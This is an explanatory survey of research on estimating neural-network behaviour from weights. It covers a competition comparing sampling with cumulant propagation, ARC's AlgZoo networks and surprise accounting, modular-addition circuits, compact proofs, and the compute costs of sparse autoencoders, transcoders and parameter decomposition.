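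Another participant, kaileh57, proved that this set is nearly the best possible, according to jamesrahenry's update of *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026). In the idealised case of infinitely wide networks of this depth, no other fixed set with the same number of directions and no negative weights could reduce the expected error by more than about 0.02%. Further progress would need a method that depends on the particular network.

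The best published score, 91 billionths, came from an entry that did use the weights in this way. Team Puffi ran a similar set of directions through the network, but also estimated the averages at the ninth layer with a form of cumulant propagation. The gap between the two estimates at that layer shows roughly how far off the sample was by chance, and the program used it to correct the final answer. Team Puffi measured a 17.6% reduction in error from this correction.

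Analysis alone did much worse. Team Puffi's entry without sampling scored 1,653 billionths, and its error was about eight times that of evenly spread directions on the same networks. In *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, keenanpepper trained a program on 500,000 random networks to do the propagation. The program had less than a quarter of the error of the hand-built method it started from, but it still scored about 1,950 billionths. keenanpepper concluded that sampling works better at this width and depth.

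*A technique census of Phase 1*, a forum survey of the write-ups, collects explanations for this. One participant, hyojun_kwon, found that an error in the estimated averages stays the same size as it passes through a layer, so the new errors from each layer add to the earlier ones. Higher-order methods stop helping as depth increases. In hyojun_kwon's tests, the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

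keenanpepper also fed the true averages and covariances into the calculation at every layer. The error then came out 18 times smaller than sampling's for the same arithmetic. Treating each layer's inputs as Gaussian is therefore accurate enough when the averages and covariances are right, and the main trouble is keeping them right for 32 layers.

The write-ups are a skewed sample of what people tried. One participant found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than their own, and nearly all of those 864 had no public explanation. Two entries on the public leaderboard also scored far better than the published methods could explain, but jamesrahenry reports that they disappeared when the organisers rescored the leaderboard.

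### Fewer layers, four times as wide

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, reducing the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. The comparison was therefore not neutral, but it did test whether the ratio matters as much as ARC's formula suggests.

504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes a third-order entry that ranked about tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard in September. It scored 5.4 billionths, about 200 times better than 504aldo's figure for sampling on networks of this shape. One person directed the research, and Claude wrote all the code.

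ARC's second-order example program had a squared error of 3,930 billionths. 504aldo's first third-order version had an error of 44.6 billionths, 88 times less. ARC's formula, without its unknown constants, predicts an improvement by a factor of n/L, which is 64 here. Adding an approximation of part of the fourth order that took little compute then halved the error.

504aldo worked mostly on reducing the computation. For networks of this shape, ARC's published third-order algorithm would take 3.7 times the compute budget. Each ReLU layer creates new departures from a Gaussian, which the later weight matrices carry forward and mix. 504aldo stored each layer's contribution separately and found that the older ones could be compressed into far fewer numbers with little loss. Leaving them out would have made the error at least six times larger. Applying Strassen's matrix multiplication method repeatedly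 saved about another quarter. The method also speeds up sampling, since running many inputs together is also a matrix multiplication. The final program used 25% of the budget.

The leaders' scores were about half of 504aldo's, with lower error and less compute. 504aldo doesn't know how they did it, but thinks they must have kept more of the fourth order and stored it some other way. The winning methods may therefore have used sampling, but 504aldo's result shows how well a method can do without it.

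Combining analysis of the weights with sampling can help at smaller budgets. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch*, a 2026 write-up of an early Phase 2 entry, describes an estimate that came three quarters from a second-order analysis and one quarter from sampling. It scored about 25% better than the baseline with 9% of the budget.

### Where the advantage changes sides

keenanpepper had asked whether width or depth decides which approach wins. Another participant measured it in a reply under keenanpepper's post, using plain second-order propagation with no fitted corrections. Sampling got the same number of FLOPs, which pays for two runs per unit of width. The table gives the squared error of the analysis divided by that of sampling, so the analysis wins wherever the number is below 1.

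| Layers | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 24 | 2.70 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 2.68 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 0.78 |

These are medians over several networks (48 networks for the deeper rows), because a few networks had very large errors under either method. The deepest rows are still noisy. For example, the figure for width 512 and 48 layers is higher than the one for width 256, which is probably chance. But the analysis clearly does better against sampling when networks are shallower or wider. With four layers, its error is much smaller than sampling's even at width 64. At 32 layers, its error is clearly larger than sampling's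 at width 128, about the same at 256, and a third as large at 1,024.

Part of the reason is that deep random networks are easier to sample. Dunbar and Aaronson's formula implies that each further ReLU layer makes the outputs for different inputs more alike, so a few runs estimate the average well. At width 256, the error of the analysis hardly changed between 24 and 48 layers, while sampling's typical error kept falling until the two were about equal.

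The analysis and sampling tie at width 256 and depth 32, although sampling did much better on the Phase 1 networks, which have the same dimensions. The results differ because the table compares the analysis with 512 runs, whereas the Phase 1 budget allowed about 65,000. A sampler can use the extra computation to do more runs, but second-order propagation has no use for it, and the third order barely helps at that depth. In Phase 2 the third order helped a great deal, so the analysis gained much more from extra computation.

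Whether reading the weights beats running the network to estimate its average behaviour depends on the network's shape and the accuracy required. In wide, shallow random networks, analysing the weights is better by a large factor. In random networks that are deep for their width, running the network on sampled inputs still beats the other published methods. Nobody knows whether a better method could change that. Wu and colleagues believe that some method without sampling can avoid getting worse with depth, but they haven't found one.

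### Why random weights are the easy case

Each neuron in a wide random network adds up hundreds of nearly independent numbers, so its input is close to a bell curve, and a few corrections from low-order cumulants are enough to describe it. Training can create dependences that low-order cumulants don't capture at all.

Suppose ten neurons each output 1 or −1. The first nine behave like independent coin tosses, and the tenth always equals the product of the other nine. Any nine of the ten are then independent, so every cumulant up to order nine that involves more than one of these neurons is zero. A ninth-order method would therefore treat all ten as independent and estimate that they all output 1 together once in 1,024 inputs, when the true rate is once in 512. Tracking every tenth-order cumulant would be impractical, since a layer of width 256 has about 10²⁴ of them.

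Random weights are extremely unlikely to produce such an arrangement, but training could produce one if it made the outputs fit the examples better. Wu and colleagues may have seen a mild form of this problem when they used their method for training. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using estimates of the average mismatch instead of sampled inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with the same number of FLOPs. They suggest this may be because their estimates are reliable only for random weights, and training moves the network away from those.

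ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so a method that works at the start of training would work throughout if ARC could also show how to update it after each training step. ARC suspects that the update would consist of advice about which high-order cumulants to track. In the example, a list of the ten neurons would be enough.

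## Can small trained networks be explained completely?

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because training hasn't arranged their weights. Training might leave regularities, so that a few facts about the weights explain the network's accuracy. Or it might leave thousands of small, helpful adjustments that follow no pattern, so that explaining the accuracy requires checking each one. Very small networks are a good test because people can examine every weight.

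ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of small networks that ARC trained on simple tasks. They have between 8 and 1,408 weights. For ARC, explaining a network means deducing from its weights how well it performs. The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC failed to explain the next one it seriously tried, which has 432.

### Finding the smaller of two numbers

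ARC has spent most of its time on networks that read a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. A network with d neurons that reads n numbers has d weights for taking in a number, d² for carrying the neurons' values from one step to the next, and nd for turning the final values into a score for each position. Its answer is the position with the highest score.

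The smallest of the three that ARC describes in detail has two neurons and reads two numbers, which makes 10 weights. The second-largest of two numbers is just the smaller one. ARC worked out a version by hand that never makes a mistake:

1. The network reads the first number, x. Neuron A becomes ReLU(x) and neuron B becomes ReLU(−x), so A − B equals x.
2. The network reads the second number, y. A becomes ReLU(y − x) and B becomes ReLU(x − y).
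3. The score for the first position is A − B, which equals y − x. The score for the second position is B − A, or x − y.

For the numbers 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network does nearly the same thing with slightly different weights. Each neuron is on or off at each of the two steps, which allows 16 settings, but only six ever occur. Each of the six occupies a wedge of the x-y plane with its tip at the origin. Within each wedge the network is linear, and the second position's score minus the first's is ax − by, where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the wedge.

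Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the line x = y, and comparing a with b in each of them is enough to prove that the network is always right there. The other two wedges contain the line, and the network is right throughout them only if a and b are equal. ARC found that a and b agree to about one part in 2,048. The network therefore switches its answer along a line tilted very slightly away from x = y, and it gets a pair of numbers wrong only if the pair falls between the two lines.

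Both numbers come from the standard bell curve, so every direction from the origin is equally likely. The error rate is therefore the share of a full circle that lies between the lines, which is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The deduction took a few arithmetic operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to match its accuracy.

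### Counting surprise

An explanation that just lists everything a network does would also give the right error rate. ARC therefore uses a second test, surprise accounting, which it set out in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

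The first term counts the facts in the explanation that could easily have been different. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given those facts.

ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight yes-or-no inputs that outputs "yes" for all 256 combinations.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106 | 107 |
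| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91 | 107 |
| One half always computes the opposite of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each "yes" carries one bit of surprise, the same as a coin toss. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "yes" three quarters of the time, so knowing that the last gate is an OR reduces the surprise to 0.415 bits. The last explanation, that the gate's two inputs are always opposite, removes the surprise completely because one input must be "yes". ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and attaching a negated copy, so there was no further pattern to find.

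ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to its weights. By this standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated facts, if no shorter explanation exists.

For the network with 10 weights, the total is about 40 bits. Checking the sign of every weight, and whether each of four weights is bigger or smaller than 1, takes 14 bits. Comparing a with b in four wedges takes another 4. In each of the other two wedges, a match to one part in 2,048 counts for 11 bits. ARC thinks training plausibly had to supply about 40 bits of selection, since the two numbers were unlikely to match so closely by chance, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement. A reply in the discussion of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* admits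 that much of the accounting is still "somewhat ambiguous or informal".

### From 10 weights to 432

Checking one linear region at a time quickly becomes impractical. The 32-weight network has four neurons and reads three numbers, so its neurons have up to 4,096 on/off settings. The 432-weight network has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers, which allows up to 2^160 settings, or about 10^48. Many of these never occur, but the number that do grows exponentially with the number of steps. At 32 bits per weight, the 432 weights take up 13,824 bits. If checking each region adds only one bit of surprise, an explanation that covers more than 13,824 regions contains more bits of surprise than the weights contain bits. Going through the regions would also take far more computation than sampling.

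The 32-weight network finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks, and its estimates of the network's accuracy were then about as good as those from sampling with the same amount of computation. To make sure this wasn't luck, ARC added random noise to the weights and averaged the errors over many altered networks. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than with the smaller one. From the analysis, ARC also learned how to build a better version by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

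The 432-weight network is right 95.3% of the time, and some of its neurons have recognisable functions. The values of neurons 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 is set to the sum of their old values, and neuron 4 is set to the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. If the list starts 3, 5, 4, the two neurons hold 0 and 3, then 3 and 2, then 5 and 0. Three other neurons compare the newest number with a maximum, which for two of them leaves out one recent number. This is useful because the second-largest number in a list is the maximum once the largest is removed. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate.

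ARC couldn't get much further with the trained network. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in its own design. The descriptions of individual neurons are also approximate, and ARC had no way to work out how much the approximations affect the answers. It therefore understands part of the network but can't use this to estimate the accuracy well. Recurrent networks may be especially difficult. ARC expects them to be much harder than MLPs even when the weights are random, because reusing the same weights makes it easier for complicated structure to arise.

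Sampling is also hard to beat here. One run of the 432-weight network takes about 6,000 FLOPs. A thousand runs take about 6 million, a small fraction of a second on a laptop, and typically estimate the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to match sampling on this network and says it would consider success a major breakthrough.

Two readers soon took up the challenge. One, replying under *AlgZoo*, found a formula for the signals reaching four of the neurons. It depends only on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation overall and about 95% in some groups of cases. But the reader had not yet looked at ten of the other neurons and didn't know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

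Keane, the other reader, found that disabling almost any neuron badly reduced the accuracy, so an explanation could leave out very little. Setting every input except the two largest to zero raised the accuracy to 100%. The pattern of active neurons was also quite stable after a large input, so the remaining steps can be merged into a single matrix, with a different matrix for each of the 90 ways to place the two largest numbers.

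This is a real simplification, but it leaves out the source of the network's mistakes. If the network is always right when it sees only the two largest numbers, its errors must come from the other eight. An accuracy estimate based on those two alone would be 100%, which is 4.7 points too high and about as inaccurate as an estimate from 20 runs. In the discussion, someone asked whether Keane could turn the argument into an estimate of the accuracy by deducing from the weights what Keane had so far only observed. Keane later posted code, but wasn't sure it met the challenge's requirements.

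The software library candle-mi now includes tools for the AlgZoo networks. Its surprise-accounting function runs a network on random inputs and counts how often a proposed explanation gives the same answer. This can test an explanation, but only by sampling, so it doesn't meet the challenge either. No successful method seems to have been published.

### Adding on a circle

The best-known attempt to explain a whole network before AlgZoo came in 2023, when Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned modular addition. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. With p = 59, for example, 40 + 30 gives 11.

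They found that the network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(k(a + b − c)), where a and b are the inputs and k is the number of times the numbers wrap around the circle. The score is highest when c is the right answer. The network adds up the scores for a handful of values of k, called frequencies, which makes the right answer stand out more clearly.

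Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Nanda and colleagues had described the inputs and outputs of the network's MLP layer, but not how the layer turned one into the other. Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use a different method, which they called the "pizza" algorithm. These networks average the two points, which gives a point in the direction halfway between them, and the MLP layer doubles that point's angle to get the angle of the sum. But Zhong and colleagues established the doubling by running the layer on every possible input, which gives no shorter description of the layer than the layer itself.

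Yip and colleagues worked out how the doubling happens in a transformer with p = 59 and 512 neurons in its MLP layer. Almost every neuron works mainly at one frequency. Each has its own offset φ on the circle, and its effect on the output has an offset of almost exactly 2φ. The offsets are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions is therefore like estimating the area under a curve from many thin rectangles, and the exact area, for φ from −π to π, is

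∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

Apart from the factor of ⅔, this is the score the network needs. The formula let Yip and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the layer's error in time proportional to the number of weights in the layer, without running all 3,481 pairs of inputs. Their standard was modest, since they counted any limit below 100% of the size of the correct output as a success. They found the same pattern in another 150 networks.

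Yip and colleagues also corrected the account of the pizza algorithm. If two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the centre and has no direction, so the algorithm should give almost no signal for that pair at that frequency. They found that the trained networks do better than this by also using a frequency twice as high.

Two papers prove that idealised versions of such networks work. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) builds ReLU networks from cosine waves and square waves, and proves that they almost surely become perfectly accurate as the number of neurons goes to infinity. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for cosine waves with random offsets. These proofs explain why the design works, but a trained network has a limited number of neurons with imperfect weights, and its accuracy depends on how much these imperfections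 affect its output.

In 2023 researchers knew the general method the network used for modular addition, but not how one important part carried it out. By the end of 2024 they could explain that part too, with limits on its error. This is good evidence that training can leave structure that an explanation can use. But modular addition has an unusually neat mathematical solution, and finding the second-largest of ten numbers may not have one that suits a network with 16 neurons.

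### Proving that a network is accurate

Another way to test an explanation is to see how much it shortens a proof of a network's performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers from different random starting points to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks have one attention layer and no MLP layer, and are right 99.92% of the time on average.

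They work by giving more weight to larger numbers and copying whatever gets the most weight. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 25 gets almost 500 times as much weight as 20. Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to write 102 procedures, each of which calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. They measured the length of each proof by the FLOPs that the calculation takes. These are four of the results:

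| Proof | FLOPs | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Avoid checking every group of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, but ignoring that some parts barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The 34-million-FLOP proof can skip every list of four different numbers because these transformers must be right about such lists if they are right about certain lists with repeated numbers. For example, if the network correctly outputs 31 for both 10, 10, 31, 5 and 20, 20, 31, 5, in every order that keeps 5 at the end, then it must also be right about 10, 20, 31, 5.

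The table's last column gives the number of values that someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the explanation is right. Proofs that left less unexplained were generally shorter. Accurate explanations also gave better guarantees. The last two proofs in the table take about the same amount of computation, but one guarantees twice the accuracy because it uses the fact that some parts of the network barely vary. Gross and colleagues call the link between understanding and proof length suggestive, and say the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

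Proving these guarantees takes a lot of computation compared with sampling. The 34-million-FLOP proof uses roughly as much as 1,000 ordinary runs, which would typically give the accuracy to within a tenth of a percentage point. The proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 95.3%, but that bound is certain, while a sample could be unrepresentative.

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because of what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. An explanation leaves out many small effects, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Suppose 100 of these effects each push a value up or down by 1. If their directions are random, they typically add up to about 10, but a proof that can't rule out all of them pushing the same way must allow for 100. If this happens in three successive layers, the allowance becomes 1,000 times too large. When Gross and colleagues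 simplified three of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was large enough to make the guarantee worthless, although the actual error was small. They suspect that there is often no short reason, or at least none a person could follow, why such errors don't build up.

ARC, which funded the work, concluded that provable guarantees won't be workable for large networks. A draft by Gabriel Wu instead analyzes the same kind of network using ARC's usual presumption that small effects are unrelated until someone points out a pattern. According to ARC, the draft's estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees, but they come with no guarantee.

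In their work on modular addition, Yip and colleagues extended compact proofs to MLP layers, which the networks in the earlier study lacked. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for comparing explanations, because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity. Neither follow-up solves the problem of structureless noise.

### What would settle it

The clearest positive result would be a method that meets ARC's challenge by estimating the 432-weight network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as sampling does with the same computation. The method would have to succeed on average over many networks, since one estimate can be right by luck. ARC suggests testing this by adding noise to the weights, which takes little computation, or, better, by training new networks from different random starting points. It has published five more networks of the same design for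 this purpose.

The better test matters because networks that do the same task can work differently inside. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied thousands of recurrent networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks, and found that equally successful networks could solve a task in very different ways internally. The proofs by Gross and colleagues applied to all 151 of their networks, but those networks had all learned the same simple method. If every network needs its own explanation, an algorithm will have to find most of them. Success would also mean much more if, as networks got larger, the work of finding an explanation grew no faster than the work of training.

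The explanation must also cover the network, not just its task. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, which addresses an earlier challenge, explains how a small transformer labelled its inputs but does not recover the rule that produced its training labels. It argues that recovering the rule was intractable because the network had never learned it. Similarly, knowing how to find the second-largest number doesn't explain why a network fails to find it 4.7% of the time.

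A negative result would require proving that a network's accuracy depends on thousands of separate details with no shorter explanation, and it is usually much harder to prove that a pattern doesn't exist than to find one. Still, repeated failures to explain networks this small would be evidence against ARC's view, especially if researchers had observed all of training and had as much computation as training used.

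## What it costs to extract the operations of large models

Nobody has fully explained AlgZoo's network of 432 weights, yet researchers regularly extract partial descriptions from models with billions of weights. This section compares the one-time computation for such a description with the computation for training and running the model. In the cases below where the amount is known, describing every layer took about 1% to 15% of the computation used for training. But these descriptions miss much of what the models do, and a complete one could take far more computation than training did.

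### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

For every token, each layer of a language model passes on a list of numbers, called activations, usually a few thousand of them. Many researchers think that the model represents a concept as a pattern across the whole list, and that the activations at any moment are roughly the sum of a few such patterns, called features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that searches for features:

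1. Researchers run the language model on billions of tokens and record the activations at one point in one layer.
2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each list of activations. Its first half, the encoder, converts the list into a much longer list of feature strengths. Its second half multiplies each feature's pattern by its strength and adds up the results. Training penalises errors and also penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths end up at zero.
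3. A person or another language model reads texts in which a feature is strong and writes a label for it.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used autoencoders to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. They asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features that contributed most to the answer, "Sacramento", included ones for Bryant, Los Angeles, California and capitals.

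An autoencoder describes a layer's output but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder describes more of the computation, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2*. It reads the input to one of the model's MLP layers and uses sparse features to predict the layer's output, so it can replace the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers.

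### Where the computation goes

Recording the activations takes little arithmetic but a lot of storage. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained autoencoders at three points in every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models, which have about 2.6 billion and 9 billion weights. Running the larger model on 8 billion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 0.03% of the compute used to train it. But the activations from a single point in one layer fill about 100 terabytes, and the whole project stored about 20,000 terabytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping the data for 10 to 100 days still usually cost at most a tenth as much as running the model again.

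Training the autoencoder takes more arithmetic, in proportion to the number of features times the number of training tokens. For the 9-billion-weight model, an autoencoder with 131,000 features has about 940 million weights. At six FLOPs per weight per token, training it on 8 billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or one ten-thousandth of the FLOPs used to train the model. The model has 42 layers with three points in each, so covering them all takes 126 autoencoders. Lieberum and colleagues also trained versions that allowed more or fewer active features, and released over 2,000 autoencoders in total.

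The compute needed for labelling is harder to estimate. McDougall and colleagues show a language model some texts that activate a feature and some that don't, ask it for an explanation, and then test whether the explanation lets a model sort a new, shuffled list of texts correctly. If this takes 5,000 tokens per feature, read by a model with 100 billion weights, labelling the 30 million features of Gemma Scope would take 3 × 10²² FLOPs, about half the compute used to train all the autoencoders.

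Checking labels properly takes more work again. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" scores well on texts that activate the feature, and its fault only shows up on the many texts containing "stop" that don't. Gao and colleagues found it extremely expensive to test for this with GPT-4. (Some researchers train language models to describe activations directly, without a list of features.)

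### The published costs on one scale

In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported extracting features from only one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They thought the model probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. They wrote that extracting every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computation than training the model had. They called this untenable and said the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

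Gemma Scope followed two months later. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of the computation that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Google DeepMind (2024), the AI laboratory that released the autoencoders, put this at about 15% of the training computation of the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2. (That model learned partly by imitating a larger one, and the comparison leaves out the cost of running the larger one.)

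*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much compute it would take to train cross-layer transcoders for the same two Gemma 2 models. Google trained the smaller model on about 2 trillion tokens and the larger one on about 8 trillion, so the estimates can be expressed as shares of the compute used to train each model.

| Extraction | FLOPs | Share of the model's training |
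|---|---|---|
| One autoencoder at one point in the 9-billion-weight model, 131,000 features | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.01% |
| Cross-layer transcoder for the 2.6-billion-weight model, 2 million features | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.2% |
| Cross-layer transcoder for the 9-billion-weight model, 5 million features | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 1.6% |
| All of Gemma Scope, 30 million features | about 6 × 10²² | 15% of the 9-billion-weight model's |

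Gemma Scope's share is high partly because it includes many versions of each autoencoder. A single set of 126 autoencoders with 131,000 features each would take 1% to 2% of the model's training compute, about the same as a cross-layer transcoder.

Extracting a model's operations takes much more computation than running the model a few times, but much less than heavy use of it. Building the transcoder for the 9-billion-weight model takes as much computation as running that model on about 370 billion tokens. The transcoder helps people understand the model, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to run it. The estimate for the smaller model implies a transcoder with about 63 billion weights, 24 times as many as the model has. Finding which features are active on a token requires using the encoder's 4.6 billion weights.

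Google DeepMind's next release, Gemma Scope 2, was much bigger. Released in December 2025, it covers Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion weights. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110,000 terabytes of data and training over a trillion weights to produce it. If every feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to every later layer, the arithmetic grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues made it grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers by skipping features that are zero. They trained these transcoders only for the two smallest models, which have at most a billion weights.

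### How much behaviour the extracted parts reproduce

Extracting features with little computation is not very useful if the features leave out most of what the model does. One test is to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Gao and colleagues did this for GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million features trained on one layer's activations over 40 billion tokens. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training computation.

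The same result can look far better when the baseline is setting that layer's activations to zero. The autoencoder recovers 98.2% of the performance lost that way. Gao and colleagues think this comparison is too easy, because zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders to replace all the MLP layers of an 18-layer research model. With their largest transcoder, the model's most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of the test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the share would probably be higher on easier text.

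To study a particular prompt, researchers add the transcoder's errors back in and copy the attention patterns (which earlier tokens each token draws on) from the original model. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but only for that prompt, and they have to run the original model first to get the errors and patterns. The resulting description doesn't explain why the model attended to those tokens. Even after researchers remove the less important parts, it often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

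A transcoder can also produce the right output through steps that differ from the model's. For example, layer 2 might compute an intermediate result that layer 3 uses. A cross-layer feature in layer 2 could write directly to the output of layer 3, and the description would omit the step layer 3 performed. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, the result of a one-week project, found that the usual penalty on active features can encourage such shortcuts. It offers only preliminary evidence that this happens in real language models.

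### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition breaks down a model's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which detects one pattern in the layer's input and adds another pattern to its output. The aim is for the model to need only a few of these pieces to process any one token.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) acknowledge in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that the early version of this method was impractical, partly because it needed so much computation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a newer version to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. A second network predicts which pieces matter for each token. The training procedure then weakens or removes the others, sometimes at random and sometimes in the combination that most changes the model's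 output, and penalises any change. Each combination requires running the whole model again, whereas an ordinary autoencoder can train on recorded activations.

The method split 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use. Processing a token required 205 of them on average. Together, the pieces contain two to five times as many numbers as the original matrices, a much smaller expansion than the transcoder's. The method also covers attention, which transcoders do not explain.

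With all the pieces included, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. This is a weak test, because the pieces are supposed to add up to nearly the original weights. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that the second network considered important, the figure fell to between 8% and 12%. It was 27% when they left in random amounts of the other pieces. These figures are similar to the 10% for GPT-4, although here the pieces replace nearly the whole model instead of one layer. But the model is tiny, and the percentages are only comparable if both models were trained with similar efficiency.

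Some of the pieces that supposedly don't matter aren't safe to remove. When a search procedure took 20 steps to look for the most damaging way to weaken them, the model still produced partly sensible text. After 160 steps, its predictions were very different from the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to survive every such attack, since complete robustness might not be desirable. In a summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they call the approach "more-or-less ready" for use at scale on models people care about.

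### Training a network that is easier to read

Another way to reduce the work of extraction is to train the model differently. In November 2025 OpenAI reported training small language models with almost all their weights fixed at zero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so it is easier to trace what affects it.

One of these models learned a small circuit that closes a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark that opened it. An early layer detects quotation marks and distinguishes single from double ones, and a later attention step copies the type of the opening mark to the place where the closing mark belongs. The circuit still works if everything else in the model is removed. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

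Training and running a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training and running an ordinary model of the same ability. If extracting the operations of an ordinary model took as much computation as training it, that would only double the one-time computation and wouldn't affect the computation needed to run the model. Sparse training is therefore an inefficient way to make extraction easier, unless someone greatly reduces the computation it requires or extraction from ordinary models never works well enough.

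### Decompilers that read weights

Software engineers use decompilers to turn machine instructions back into readable code. A network could learn to translate weights into code in the same way, and after training it would need no activations from the network it was decompiling. To train it, researchers need many networks whose programs they already know. They can get these from Tracr, which converts programs in a simple language called RASP into transformer weights. In 2023, Langosco and colleagues used Tracr to train a network that translates such weights back into RASP.

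In a separate project, an independent researcher trained a decompiler on about 550,000 of these compiled transformers. It produced a program equivalent to the original for 73% of the test transformers. But the decompiler was about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiled. At that ratio, a decompiler for a model with a trillion weights would have a quadrillion weights. Compiled weights are also much tidier than trained ones, and nobody has a large collection of capable trained models with known programs to train a decompiler on.

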